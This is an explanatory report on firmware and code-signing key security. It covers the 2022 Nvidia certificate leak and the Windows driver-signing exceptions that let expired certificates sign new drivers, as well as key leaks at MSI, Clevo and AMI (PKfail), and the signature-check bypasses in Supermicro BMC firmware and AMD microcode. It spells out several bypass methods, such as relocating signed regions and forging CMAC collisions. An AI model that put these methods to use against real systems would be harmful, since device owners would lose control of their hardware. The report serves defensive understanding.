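A year later, Lapsus$ was demanding that Nvidia do the same thing deliberately, in firmware and for the whole 30 series. HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* quotes a message in which the group also offered to sell what seems to have been a bypass for the limiter.

### The two certificates and the malware

VeriSign, a certificate authority, issued both certificates to Nvidia. One was valid from September 1, 2011, to September 1, 2014, and the other from July 27, 2015, to July 26, 2018. Both had expired years before the theft.

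Since strangers were able to make new signatures that matched these certificates, the leak must also have included the private keys.

Security researcher Florian Roth found signed copies of two hacking tools on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files for viruses. One, Mimikatz, extracts passwords from a computer's memory, and the other, Kernel Driver Utility, can be used to hijack running processes. Another researcher, Mehmet Ergene, found more, including a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control someone else's computer. *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (Dissent, 2022) summarizes a report that also lists backdoors and Cobalt Strike beacons. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for testing a company's defenses, but criminals also use it to control machines they have broken into.

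Reports conflict on which Nvidia certificates the malware used. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, every sample used the one that expired in 2014. But TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* describes suspicious files, collected by researchers, that used at least two Nvidia certificates.

Many of these samples were ordinary programs, which Windows will run without a signature. A signature in Nvidia's name made them look less suspicious, because Windows shows fewer warnings for signed programs and some security products treat a known publisher's signature as a sign that a file is safe.

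A stolen certificate is more useful for signing a malicious driver. By default, Windows refuses to install unsigned drivers because drivers run in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, and can switch off security software from there. An attacker with administrator rights and a suitable signature could still install a malicious driver. The reports from March 2022 warn of this but don't describe an attacker using an Nvidia-signed driver on a victim's machine.

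### Why Windows accepted an expired certificate

A publisher can normally sign software only until its certificate expires, but software signed before then can keep working if it has a timestamp. The timestamp is a statement from an independent service that the signature existed at a certain time. Without it, a computer can't tell whether someone signed a file in 2013 or in 2022.

Windows had extra rules for drivers because of an older system called cross-signing. Chappell's *Back Doors for Cross-Signed Drivers* explains that a company bought a certificate from an authority Microsoft had approved, kept the private key and signed its own drivers. Microsoft vetted the authority but didn't have to see the drivers.

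In April 2015 Microsoft announced that it would sign all new kernel drivers for Windows 10 itself. One of the reasons that Microsoft (2015) gave was the risk of companies losing their signing keys or having them stolen. Microsoft only began to enforce the rule in 2016, with version 1607 of Windows 10, and it made exceptions so that old hardware would keep working. According to Microsoft (2016), a cross-signed driver could still load if any of these conditions applied:

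- the user had upgraded the computer from an earlier version of Windows;
- Secure Boot was off;
- the driver's certificate dated from before July 29, 2015, and came from a supported authority.

The cutoff, July 29, 2015, is the day Microsoft released Windows 10. A Microsoft employee had already described it in an interview with OSR (2015), a consulting and training company for driver developers. Microsoft wanted to protect existing drivers, but the condition depends on when the certificate was issued rather than the driver's age, so a new driver signed with an old certificate's key can still meet it.

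The date exception applied even to new installations with Secure Boot on, and some coverage missed its importance. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* suggests that the threat was mainly to older systems, since newer versions of Windows 10 with Secure Boot required an extended validation (EV) certificate, for which the authority checks the buyer's identity more thoroughly. Nvidia's leaked certificates weren't EV certificates, but Microsoft states that Windows itself doesn't require them for drivers. Companies need an EV certificate to open an account for submitting drivers to Microsoft, and a thief with an old certificate doesn't need an account.

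VeriSign issued the 2011 certificate almost four years before the July 29, 2015 cutoff, so it clearly qualifies. It had also expired before the cutoff. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) reports Demirkapi's explanation that Windows accepts certificates from before that date without a timestamp, even if they have expired. A thief could therefore sign a new driver in March 2022 and leave out the timestamp.

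The 2015 certificate predates the cutoff by two days. Demirkapi applied the same explanation to it, but Microsoft's 2015 guidance conflicts with it. According to the text quoted in OSR (2015), a driver without a timestamp stops working when its certificate expires, if the expiry date is after July 29, 2015. Under that rule, a driver signed with this certificate but not timestamped would have stopped working in July 2018. The exceptions described later in Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* don't mention timestamps, so they don't settle the disagreement. If Tom's Hardware is right that all the malware used the older certificate, that would fit the stricter 2015 rule.

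A thief who needed a timestamp for the 2015 certificate could forge one. A legitimate timestamp service would have recorded the real date in 2022, which would not have helped. *Old certificate, new signature*, published in July 2023 by the security research group Cisco Talos, described two free tools, available since 2018 and 2019, that get around this. They make the signing software read a false date and accept an expired certificate as valid. One also replaces the real timestamp service with a fake one. Cisco Talos found that attackers had used such tools to deploy thousands of malicious drivers.

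In one place, Cisco Talos describes the loophole as covering drivers with a timestamp before July 29, 2015. If Windows applied that condition, a forged timestamp for Nvidia's second certificate would have to fall on July 27 or 28, 2015. A forger can choose any date, so both certificates were probably usable for new drivers, though using the 2011 certificate took less work.

The other exceptions were weak too. Chappell found that Windows 10 checked whether a user had upgraded the computer by reading a setting in the registry, the database where Windows stores its configuration. An attacker with administrator rights could change that setting, then install a cross-signed driver after a restart. Removing only the date exception would not have prevented this.

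### Did the theft put GPU firmware at risk?

TechTarget warned that attackers could disguise malware as Nvidia firmware updates. An attacker could write a fake update program, sign it with a leaked certificate and persuade someone to run it on Windows. The program could then steal files or even try to install modified firmware on the GPU.

But that certificate wouldn't make the GPU accept the modified firmware. The chip's own signature checks don't depend on Windows, and public descriptions of them don't include VeriSign's certificates or Microsoft's exceptions. The stolen certificates might help an attacker distribute or install firmware, but they wouldn't provide the signature the GPU requires.

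Lapsus$ could in principle have stolen the GPU firmware keys as well. The press reports list firmware among the files the group claimed to have, but none mentions a leaked key for signing it. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the keys were safe, because most of the claimed 1 TB wasn't in the first archive and anyone who had such a key would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

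The group's behavior is also weak evidence that it didn't have the key. It asked Nvidia to issue firmware without the mining limit, and it claimed that its own tool could bypass the limit without new firmware. With a working firmware key, it could perhaps have signed the update itself and sold it to miners. But it may have had the key without knowing how to use it, or have preferred to make Nvidia give in publicly.

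Stolen source code and Falcon documents could help an attacker find mistakes in the code that checks signatures. If Lapsus$ really had the Falcon material, this may have been the theft's most serious consequence for GPU firmware. Unlike a stolen key, though, the material wouldn't let an attacker forge a signature without first finding such a mistake.

The Windows certificates also posed little direct danger to most AI servers. Nvidia's own DGX systems run Linux, which has its own rules for loading drivers. But the engineers who manage those servers may well use Windows computers, and Mimikatz is designed to steal the kind of passwords that would let an intruder into the servers.

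### Microsoft's response, from 2022 to 2026

In March 2022, David Weston, Microsoft's vice president for enterprise and operating system security, explained on Twitter how administrators could write a custom policy to limit which Nvidia drivers Windows can load. Roth and Ergene published search rules that security teams could use to find files signed with the leaked certificates. These measures worked only if administrators knew about the problem and had the skill to act, and Tom's Hardware called the blocking policy an advanced configuration process.

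Revoking the certificates for everyone, as many observers hoped Microsoft would, could also block legitimate Nvidia drivers, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. After the Talos research in 2023, Microsoft blocked every certificate the researchers had listed. Nvidia's two weren't on that list, so we can't tell from this whether Microsoft ever blocked them.

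Microsoft made a broader change in 2026. It had ended its cross-signing program in 2021, and all of the program's certificates had since expired, but Windows still trusted some drivers signed with them. On March 26, *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) announced that Windows would stop trusting these drivers by default. The policy arrived with the April 2026 update for Windows 11 (versions 24H2, 25H2 and 26H1) and Windows Server 2025. It lets a kernel driver load only if Microsoft has signed it through its certification program or if it is on an allow list of reputable cross-signed drivers. Microsoft used two years of data on which drivers people's computers load to draw up the policy.

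The policy starts in evaluation mode on each computer, in which Windows records drivers that would break the policy but still lets them load. Blocking starts only after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on Windows Server). If a driver that breaks the policy loads during this time, both counters reset to zero, so a computer that keeps loading such drivers stays in evaluation mode.

Once blocking is on, malware can't easily switch it off. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* describes a manual procedure for turning off blocking, in which the user disables Secure Boot in the computer's firmware settings, deletes the policy files and restarts. Organizations can also allow their own private drivers, but they must sign that permission with one of the top keys in the computer's Secure Boot hierarchy.

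Once a computer reaches the blocking stage, the policy removes the date exception that made Nvidia's old certificates useful. But Windows 10 and older versions of Windows Server aren't among the systems Microsoft listed. The policy also covers only kernel drivers, so it doesn't block ordinary programs such as the signed copies of Mimikatz.

Evaluation mode leaves another gap. If an attacker got a driver signed with an Nvidia certificate onto a computer still being evaluated, Windows would load the driver and reset the counters to zero. If the driver loaded again after every restart, the computer might never start blocking. This follows from Microsoft's published rules, though nobody has reported an attacker doing it.

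The allow list could matter even on computers that do block drivers. Microsoft's page describes it as covering "specific drivers and publishers" but doesn't name them. Nvidia's old drivers could plausibly be included, since the list exists to keep widely used hardware working. A newly signed malicious driver would still fail if the list identifies drivers by their exact files, but the stolen key would still work if the list accepts anything signed with one of Nvidia's old certificates.

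## How are signing keys kept, and how have vendors lost them?

Nvidia must have kept the private keys for its two leaked certificates somewhere that intruders could copy them. Vendors have well-known ways to prevent this, but keys have still turned up in stolen source code, finished products and a public download. Intruders at Adobe got the signatures they wanted without taking a key.

### From source code to a published release

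In a typical firmware release, according to Cooper and colleagues, one organization controls everything from the source code to the part of the device that checks signatures. A GPU maker's bug fix, for example, goes through six steps, and different people could interfere at each one.

1. Developers add the fix to a version control system, which records who changed what. Any of them could slip in a harmful line, and so could an intruder with a developer's password or a supplier whose code the vendor includes.
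2. A build server turns the source code into a firmware image. Whoever runs that server, or has broken into it, can add code that appears nowhere in the source.
3. Testers sign the image with a test key and try it on lab devices. Many people may have access to that key, which is harmless as long as customers' devices reject it.
4. One or more approvers examine the code and submit it for release. An approver could pass a bad image on purpose, or could simply miss the problem.
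5. The signing system confirms that the submission meets its requirements and signs the image with the production key. An administrator of this system might be able to change the requirements or authorize a new account.
6. The vendor publishes the signed image. The staff who do this can't alter it without breaking the signature, but they can release the wrong one. Nvidia's 470.05 driver, with its internal development code, reached the public through a mistake of this kind.

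A thief with a copy of the production key can skip the first five steps. An intruder who tampers with the firmware image before step 5 doesn't need the key, because the vendor's own system will sign the image.

### The controls

An HSM keeps the key from being copied. The signing software sends it the image's digest, and the HSM returns only the signature. The digest is a few dozen random-looking bytes, which can't show whether the image contains a bug fix or a backdoor, and the HSM signs any digest an authorized account submits.

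People therefore have to judge what gets signed. Cooper and colleagues recommend that vendors keep a list of who may submit code for each project, separate those people from the signing system's administrators, and consider requiring two people to approve each release. An intruder would then have to take over two approvers' accounts instead of one, though this helps less if both approvers trust the output of the same compromised build server.

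Test signing should have its own system, and test keys should not chain to the same root key as production keys. Otherwise, a device that trusts that root might accept a test build as genuine.

A vendor can limit the damage from a theft by using a different key for each product. Binarly, a firmware security company, counted the Platform Keys (the top keys in the Secure Boot hierarchy) in firmware that vendors released between 2021 and 2025. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) lists 178 different keys for Lenovo, 28 for Dell, four for Supermicro and two for Hewlett Packard Enterprise. These counts depend partly on how many firmware images Binarly had from each company. But if four keys cover all of Supermicro's products, losing one would expose a much larger share of them than losing one of Lenovo's keys would expose of Lenovo's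 products.

The vendor can keep its most valuable key, the root key that devices trust, offline because it uses that key only to certify the keys that sign releases. The HSM that holds the root key can spend most of the year disconnected in a safe. If someone steals a release key, the vendor can certify a new one without changing the root key in every device, though the devices still need a way to reject the old one. Cooper and colleagues advise against making even the root key permanent, because if it were stolen, nobody could repair the devices that trust it. BlueField cards don't follow this advice, since they store a hash of the public key in fuses.

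The signing system should log every use of a key, and an intruder in that system shouldn't be able to overwrite old entries. Someone then has to compare the log with the list of releases, because a signature that matches no release may be the only sign of misuse. The log won't show signatures made with a stolen copy of the key.

### MSI: keys among the stolen files

In March 2023 the extortion group Money Message attacked MSI, a maker of laptops and motherboards, and claimed to have taken 1.5 TB of data. According to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, the group demanded $4 million and began publishing the files when, it said, MSI decided not to pay. Binarly found three types of private key in the leaked source code (*Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys*, 2023).

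| Type of key | What a thief could sign | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware image signing keys | MSI firmware updates | 57 MSI products |
| Intel Boot Guard keys | The first firmware that the host's processor runs | 116 or 166 MSI products |
| Intel OEM Platform Key | Parts of the firmware, and tokens that unlock debugging | Devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs (no total given) |

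The figure of 116 comes from Help Net Security and Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*. Binarly's own July 2023 article gives 166, without explaining the difference.

The Boot Guard keys are the most serious loss. Boot Guard is Intel's check on the system firmware. The device maker sets fuses in the chipset to the hash of a public key. That key verifies the Key Manifest, which contains the hash of a second public key. The second key verifies the Boot Policy Manifest, which contains the hash of the first block of firmware. Someone with both private keys can change that block, put its new hash in the Boot Policy Manifest and re-sign the manifests, and the computer will accept the modified firmware.

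MSI can't fix these machines by making new keys, because nobody can change the fused hash. An attacker still needs a way to write to the computer's flash memory. MSI urged customers to download firmware only from its own website, which protects them from fake downloads but not from an intruder already on the machine.

The debugging key may be left over from development. Binarly says finished hardware should reject such keys, but it also found this one on devices from five other makers and in ASUS source code. An attacker with the key could create tokens that give control over parts of the computer through a USB port.

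Binarly also traced Boot Guard keys from a separate 2022 leak involving Lenovo firmware to devices from Intel and Supermicro. It suggested that Intel might be generating keys for device makers, but Intel told BleepingComputer that system manufacturers generate their own. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) describes leaked Boot Guard keys that Intel had distributed in its reference code, the sample firmware that device makers build on. Some makers may have left those sample keys in place, which could reconcile the two accounts.

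If MSI had generated and kept its keys in an HSM, the intruders could have copied the source code without getting the keys. The companies that shared keys also needed separate ones, so that a breach at one company couldn't expose another's products. Binarly compared MSI's public firmware images with earlier releases and concluded that the intruders hadn't planted malicious code in them.

### PKfail: test keys in finished products

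American Megatrends (AMI), whose BMC software Nvidia's security team attacked, also supplies system firmware to computer makers. Its reference code included sample Platform Keys, which it apparently expected the makers to replace. Many makers shipped the sample keys, although the certificates were named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK".

Binarly noticed one of these keys while adding Secure Boot support to its scanning product. It then scanned about 80,000 firmware images from more than a decade and found untrusted Platform Keys in over 10% of them. Among images from the latest four years, the share was 8%. Binarly found 22 different keys on almost 850 device models.

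A sample key is dangerous once an attacker has its private half, and Binarly found the private half of one in a leak. Someone, allegedly an employee of another manufacturer, had put firmware source code and the key in a public GitHub repository. The key was in an encrypted file with a four-character password. The repository stayed online for at least four months, and copies of it for five. Judging by when it first appeared, the leaked key is the one Binarly found in 364 products from Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro, including gaming laptops and server motherboards.

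An attacker with the leaked Platform Key and administrator access to one of the machines can use ordinary Secure Boot tools to sign a new Key Exchange Key (KEK, which Microsoft calls a Key Enrollment Key). The attacker can then use the new key to add a malicious program to the list of allowed software. After a restart, the program runs before the operating system, with Secure Boot still on. Binarly demonstrated this on a Gigabyte device.

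The problem was already public in 2016, when a vulnerability notice described AMI's test keys in Lenovo products. In 2019 LVFS, a service that distributes firmware updates to Linux users, began searching firmware images for the words "DO NOT TRUST", but the search misses keys in compressed parts of an image. The number of affected images fell between 2017 and 2020 and then rose again.

The second round of publicity seems to have worked better than the first. In October 2025 Matrosov and Pagani reported finding almost no affected firmware from that year. Older images were affected more often. Users had submitted 13,125 images to Binarly's free checker, and 1,380 of them (10.5%) had untrusted keys. People with a reason to worry are probably more likely to submit an image, so that figure may overstate how common the problem is.

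AMI meant to share the sample keys with its customers, so an HSM at AMI would not have prevented PKfail. Each computer maker should have generated its own Platform Key, and an automatic check before release could have rejected any image that contained a known test key. Matrosov and Pagani also found a test key in use beyond Secure Boot, for Supermicro's BMC firmware.

### Clevo: keys in a public download

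Clevo makes laptops and firmware that other brands sell under their own names. One of its firmware update packages included user manuals, internal tools and a program called BootGuardKey.exe, which contained the private keys for both of Boot Guard's manifests.

A user posted the discovery on Win-Raid, a firmware forum, and in March 2025 the researcher Thierry Laurion alerted Binarly. The company extracted the keys and confirmed that their public halves matched the ones in laptop firmware. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists 15 affected firmware images, mostly for Gigabyte laptops. Eleven were the latest version for their device, and the newest was from February 2025.

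Clevo exposed its signing keys, without a break-in, by publicly releasing a signing tool that contained them. The tool would not have needed to contain the keys if it had sent its signing requests to a hardware security module (HSM). Scanning the package for private keys before release would have been a simpler safeguard, and comparing its contents with a list of intended files should also have caught the mistake.

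The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities, published *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) seven months after Laurion's report. According to the notice, Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package but had announced no steps to fix the affected computers. Clevo may be able to do little for laptops it has already sold, because the hash of the old key is in the fuses.

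### Adobe: signatures without the key

Adobe kept its code-signing keys in HSMs in physically secure buildings, but in 2012 intruders used one of those keys to sign malware. *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) reproduces the company's explanation.

The intruders got into one Adobe machine and from there reached a build server, which Adobe had authorized to request signatures as part of its normal work. They submitted two malicious files through the standard procedure, and the signing service signed both. One was a version of pwdump7, a tool that extracts password hashes from Windows, and the other was a malicious add-on for web servers. Adobe said its investigation had confirmed that the signing key never left the hardware security module (HSM).

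Adobe had given the server's account access to the source code of only one product and no rights in the signing infrastructure except to request signatures, but that right was all the intruders needed. The server's configuration also fell short of Adobe's own standards, and nobody had noticed this when setting it up.

Adobe discovered the breach when it found the two files with valid Adobe signatures (iTnews, *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware*). A company representative told Computerwoche that intruders seemed to have first compromised the server in late July (*Hackers compromise Adobe server, use it to digitally sign malicious files*). Adobe made the breach public on September 27. US-CERT's *Adobe Releases Security Bulletin About Code Signing Certificate* (2012) announced that the revocation on October 4 would cover all software signed after July 10. Adobe chose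 a cutoff earlier than the suspected break-in, presumably to be safe.

A person checking each file before signing could have stopped this attack. Adobe afterward shut down the signing service and added offline human verification of every file, according to The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012). Regularly comparing the signing log with Adobe's releases might also have revealed the two extra signatures within days.

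The HSM still limited the damage, because the intruders could sign nothing more once Adobe disconnected the signing service. But anyone who downloaded MSI's keys can keep using them as long as people own the affected machines.

### What the rules require

The strictest public rules on key storage come from the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and software companies, and cover code-signing certificates like the two that Nvidia lost. In April 2022, the forum adopted a measure that requires publishers to protect their private keys in hardware that meets at least Level 2 of FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the standard that the H100 passed, or an international equivalent (Common Criteria EAL 4+). Publishers may use a cloud service that has such hardware. Since June 1, 2023, certificate authorities have had to make sure that customers generate, store and use their keys this way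 (CA/Browser Forum, 2022).

Before then, the rules were looser for ordinary certificates than for extended validation certificates. Bruce Morton of the certificate authority Entrust explains in *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) that a company could generate an ordinary key in software, which made it easy to pass around. Nvidia's stolen certificates were ordinary ones from 2011 and 2015. The rules of the time may well have allowed Nvidia to keep the private keys in files, though it isn't known where Nvidia kept them. Nvidia could have destroyed each key when its certificate expired, years before the theft.

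These rules have two large gaps. They deal with where a key is stored, so they wouldn't have prevented the misuse of Adobe's key, which was already in an HSM. They also apply only to certificates from public certificate authorities. A GPU with a key built into its hardware doesn't need such a certificate, so no certificate authority can withhold one from a GPU maker that keeps its firmware key on an engineer's laptop.

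The closest thing to a common standard for firmware keys is the white paper by Cooper and colleagues, who worked at NIST and the US National Security Agency (NSA). It covers the approvals and logs that the CA/Browser Forum's storage rules leave out, but it only makes recommendations. According to the paper, if a device doesn't use a certificate authority, trust rests solely on possession of the private key, and replacing that key later is hard.

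### Preparing for quantum computers

All these controls work only if an attacker can't calculate the private key from the public one. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could do this for RSA by factoring the number *n* in the public key. Nobody is known to have built one, but a chip sold today could still be in use when someone does.

The NSA has set a schedule for national security systems, which include US military and intelligence networks. Stern (2025), a presentation by an NSA official, gives these dates:

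- From 2027, the agency expects newly acquired systems to be capable of quantum-resistant cryptography.
- By 2030, it expects this capability in all equipment on these systems.
- By 2031, it expects the systems to use it.

A later presentation, Stern (2026), gives the same dates. According to Encryption Consulting, which sells services in this area, firmware signing has a separate, earlier timetable, under which vendors should have supported the new signatures by 2025 and should use only those by 2030.

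In the 2025 presentation, Stern also advises that new hardware will probably need a quantum-resistant signature at its root of trust. Nvidia's driver code for Hopper and Blackwell allows up to 384 bytes for the signature on the first firmware stage, but a signature in ML-DSA-87, one of the schemes the NSA has approved for firmware, takes 4,627 bytes. To use ML-DSA-87 on these GPUs, Nvidia would at least have to change the format, and the code that checks the signature may be in read-only memory.

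The NSA has also approved two older schemes, LMS and XMSS, which build signatures from a hash function. They are attractive for firmware because their security depends on little besides that function, but their keys are much harder to manage.

In a simplified version of these signatures, the signer picks a secret number *x* and applies the hash function to it 15 times in a row, which gives the public value *y*. To sign a digit *a* between 0 and 15, the signer reveals the result after *a* steps. The device applies the hash function another *15 − a* times and checks that the result is *y*. The signer has a separate chain for each digit of the firmware's digest.

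Anyone who sees the result after nine steps can hash it once more to get a valid signature for 10, but can't work backward to 8. To stop attackers from raising digits, the signer also signs a checksum that falls whenever a digit of the digest rises, so any forgery would require working backward on at least one chain.

If the signer uses the same chains for a second release, an attacker can take whichever revealed value is closer to the start of each chain and calculate everything after it. This includes the checksum's chains, so the checksum no longer blocks every forgery. The attacker tries variations of a malicious image until they have or can calculate the chain value for every digit of its digest and checksum, which takes far less work than forging a signature from one release.

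So each set of chains can be used for only one signature. LMS and XMSS allow more by generating many one-time keys in advance and combining their public values in a tree of hashes. The device stores only the value at the top. A tree with *t* levels allows *2^t* signatures, or 1,024 if *t* is 10. A vendor that signed a test build every night with a 10-level key would run out of signatures in less than three years.

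An LMS or XMSS signer must record which one-time keys it has used, and ordinary precautions such as backups can make that record wrong. If a vendor backs up its HSM after 400 signatures, signs 20 more releases, and then restores the backup because the HSM has failed, the next 20 signatures will reuse one-time keys. Reuse can also happen if two HSMs in different cities have copies of the key and don't coordinate. A vendor can keep several emergency copies of an RSA key without this danger. Encryption Consulting's *CNSA 2 and Quantum Resistant Code Signing* warns that any reuse breaks the security of LMS and XMSS, and says that both require certified HSMs and strict tracking, without exception.

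One solution is a tree of trees, where a top key certifies several smaller trees and each HSM gets one of them. The NSA doesn't allow this. In a public reply to Stern (2024) in *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0*, the cryptographer John Mattsson thanked the agency for making that clear. A vendor that wants a spare HSM may therefore have to give it a separate key and build both public keys into every device before selling it.

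Mattsson also welcomed the confirmation that vendors can use ML-DSA-87 for firmware. ML-DSA-87 has no one-time keys to track, so a vendor can back up its signing key normally, but the algorithm relies on newer mathematics.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can learn a lot from public firmware files. Binarly found PKfail by extracting public keys and noticing that unrelated companies used the same ones. It also examined the certificates on an Intel module that checks some of the most privileged code on a computer. It found that 68% had expired and that a few recent devices had debug certificates. Matrosov and Pagani don't consider this a vulnerability, but they see room for better practice.

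The same approach could work for GPUs. The firmware files for Hopper and Blackwell contain the public key, so a researcher could compare files to see whether Nvidia reuses a key across products or ever changes it. If a vendor moved to LMS, each signature would include the number of the one-time key that produced it. If public releases carried numbers 40 and 43 and the vendor used its keys in order, it must have made two signatures that it never published, and a customer could ask what they were for.

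The private signing key is much harder to investigate than the public key. Nvidia's signing tool for ConnectX cards supports a hardware security module (HSM), but that doesn't establish where Nvidia keeps its own keys. A customer can't tell from a signed image how many copies of the private key exist, who can request a signature, whether two people approved the signature on that image, or whether anyone reads the signing log.

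Google researchers found that AMD processors from Zen 1 to at least Zen 4 checked microcode using an example key from a NIST publication. This wasn't AMD's private signing key, but it was a poor choice that let the researchers create microcode updates the processors accepted. Customers had no practical way to notice the problem.

After a signing key leaks, customers may not hear from their server maker whether its products are affected. CERT/CC's notice on the Clevo leak lists 25 companies and organizations. Seven are marked "not affected", and two of those, AMI and Google, supplied a written statement. The other 18, including Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro, are marked "unknown" and have no statement. This doesn't mean that they used Clevo's keys, and some may have had nothing to do with its firmware. But a customer who wanted to rule it out would have had to extract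 the keys from the firmware and compare them with Clevo's.

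## Can firmware be replaced without the signing key?

Firmware can be replaced without the signing key if the device checks signatures badly, even if the vendor keeps the key in an HSM and requires two approvers for every release. Supermicro, which makes servers and motherboards, needed three rounds of fixes for one such flaw in its BMC firmware. Researchers have also bypassed AMD's check on processor microcode and found that Arm's Mali GPUs didn't check their firmware at all. Nvidia has had comparable flaws, mostly in older products.

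### Supermicro let the image describe itself

An administrator can upload a new firmware image to a Supermicro BMC, and the firmware already running there checks it before writing it to flash. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, an article for Binarly, divides the check into three steps:

1. The BMC reads a public key from its current firmware and a signature from the uploaded image. The signature is usually RSA with a 4,096-bit key.
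2. The BMC reads a table inside the uploaded image that lists the firmware's regions. It joins all the regions that count as signed and computes their digest.
3. The BMC uses the public key to test whether the signature fits the digest.

Step 2 is flawed because the table comes from the same image that the BMC is checking. The attacker cannot change the public key, and the cryptography is sound.

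If the signed regions are *R₁* to *Rₙ*, the BMC computes *h = H(R₁ ‖ R₂ ‖ … ‖ Rₙ)*, where *‖* means concatenation. The digest depends on the bytes and their order, but not on where they are in the file. An attacker can therefore move Supermicro's code to an unused part of the image, put hostile code in its old place, and supply a table that points to the moved code. The BMC then hashes the moved code, accepts the signature, and installs the image with the hostile code in it.

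### Three rounds of fixes

Nvidia's offensive security team found the original flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Binarly then bypassed that fix and the next one, and found the same mistake in a second version of the check on other Supermicro products.

| Vulnerability | Disclosed | What the BMC failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | Whether the table was Supermicro's |
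| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | Whether an attacker had put another table ahead of the original |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | Whether the table was Supermicro's (second version of the check) |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | Whether the signature covered the table that the BMC was using |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | Whether the signature covered the whole table (second version) |

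Supermicro's first fix limited where regions could be and which ones could count as signed. But the BMC still searched the image for a table and used the first one it found, so Binarly placed its own table before the original.

The next fix required the table to be in a fixed place and to contain an entry covering that place. The entry didn't have to cover the whole table, so a one-byte entry was enough. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) points out that this fix also removed the restrictions the first one had added.

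The January 2026 fix addresses the original mistake differently on the two boards that Binarly tested. On the X12STW-F, the BMC now makes sure that the table it uses is the same one it hashes, so any change to the table changes the digest. On the X13SEM-F, entries can now start at only two positions, so an attacker cannot rearrange the important code. Ivanov reviewed both fixes and concluded that they work.

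Supermicro took a year to resolve the problem, although it responded quickly to at least one report. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the company confirmed CVE-2025-12007 eight days after Binarly reported it in October 2025.

### What Binarly showed on the two boards

On the X12STW-F, Binarly replaced the bootloader, one of the first programs the BMC runs at startup. On the X13SEM-F, Binarly changed 512 bytes of the BMC's Linux kernel, installed the image, and confirmed through the board's debugging pins that the modified kernel was running.

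The X13SEM-F has a root of trust feature meant to protect the BMC's startup, but Ivanov found that it checks only the bootloader, so a modified kernel starts normally. Binarly had earlier reported that this feature relied on test keys, and Supermicro had replied that other code also authenticated the image with production keys. CVE-2025-6198 showed that that authentication could fail too.

Binarly sells firmware security products, so it benefits when customers worry about firmware, and both of Ivanov's articles promote its scanner. But Supermicro confirmed all four vulnerabilities that Binarly reported, and Binarly published its test images.

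An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC or must trick an administrator into uploading the image. Binarly rates CVE-2025-12007 at 7.2 out of 10. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives it 8.4, according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, because it assumes an attacker with local access needs no special privileges. CISA's January 2026 entry for CVE-2025-12006, also published by MITRE, records no known exploitation.

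An attacker with administrator access to the BMC can already control the server, but the operator can lock them out by changing the password and clean the host by reinstalling its operating system. Neither step removes hostile BMC firmware. Since the running firmware checks the next update, hostile firmware could presumably also reject a clean image or falsely report that it was installed.

A wide range of Supermicro products use the first version of the check, but Ivanov doesn't say whether these include GPU servers. Operators may also have to get the fix from a company other than Supermicro. For example, *Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026* (2026), from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, directs Thomas-Krenn customers to updates for its products.

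### Doubts about the last fix

Ivanov found that the latest firmware for both boards contains the same public key as earlier versions, so Supermicro hadn't changed its signing keys. Old images with the flawed check therefore still have valid signatures. The new firmware rejects them only because their regions are in places it no longer allows. On the X12STW-F, for example, Supermicro moved the kernel. That blocks a downgrade for now, but Ivanov recommends new keys as the proper fix.

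Ivanov also questioned where the check runs. On the X13SEM-F, the flawed code ran in OP-TEE, a protected environment separate from the BMC's main operating system. Supermicro put the new checks in an ordinary software library in the main system. An attacker with root privileges (full control) on that system could potentially bypass them. Ivanov couldn't see why Supermicro had done this.

An attacker with administrator access to the BMC's web page doesn't necessarily have root privileges, but could gain them through a bug. Along with CVE-2024-10237, Nvidia's team reported two memory errors in the code that reads uploaded images, either of which could let an attacker run code on the BMC. Supermicro has patched both, but another bug like them could let an attacker tamper with the new checks.

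### AMD used the wrong kind of function

AMD's use of a NIST example key in its microcode check was part of EntrySign, a flaw that Google researchers disclosed in 2025, but the flaw's root cause was a different mistake.

In place of a hash function, AMD had used CMAC, according to Google's explanation, which Openwall (2025) quotes. CMAC is a message authentication code, which lets two people who share a secret key detect changes to their messages. It divides the message into blocks *m₁*, *m₂* and so on, and computes a chain of values:

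*cᵢ = Eₖ(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ)*

Here *Eₖ* is encryption with the key *k*, and *⊕* combines two blocks bit by bit. The result is the last value after a small adjustment.

The result is unpredictable only to someone without *k*, because anyone who has it can decrypt as well as encrypt and so work backward from any result they want. They can alter the message and then choose one block that cancels out the change. The altered microcode then has the same digest as AMD's original, so AMD's genuine signature is valid for both. A proper hash function has no key that makes this possible.

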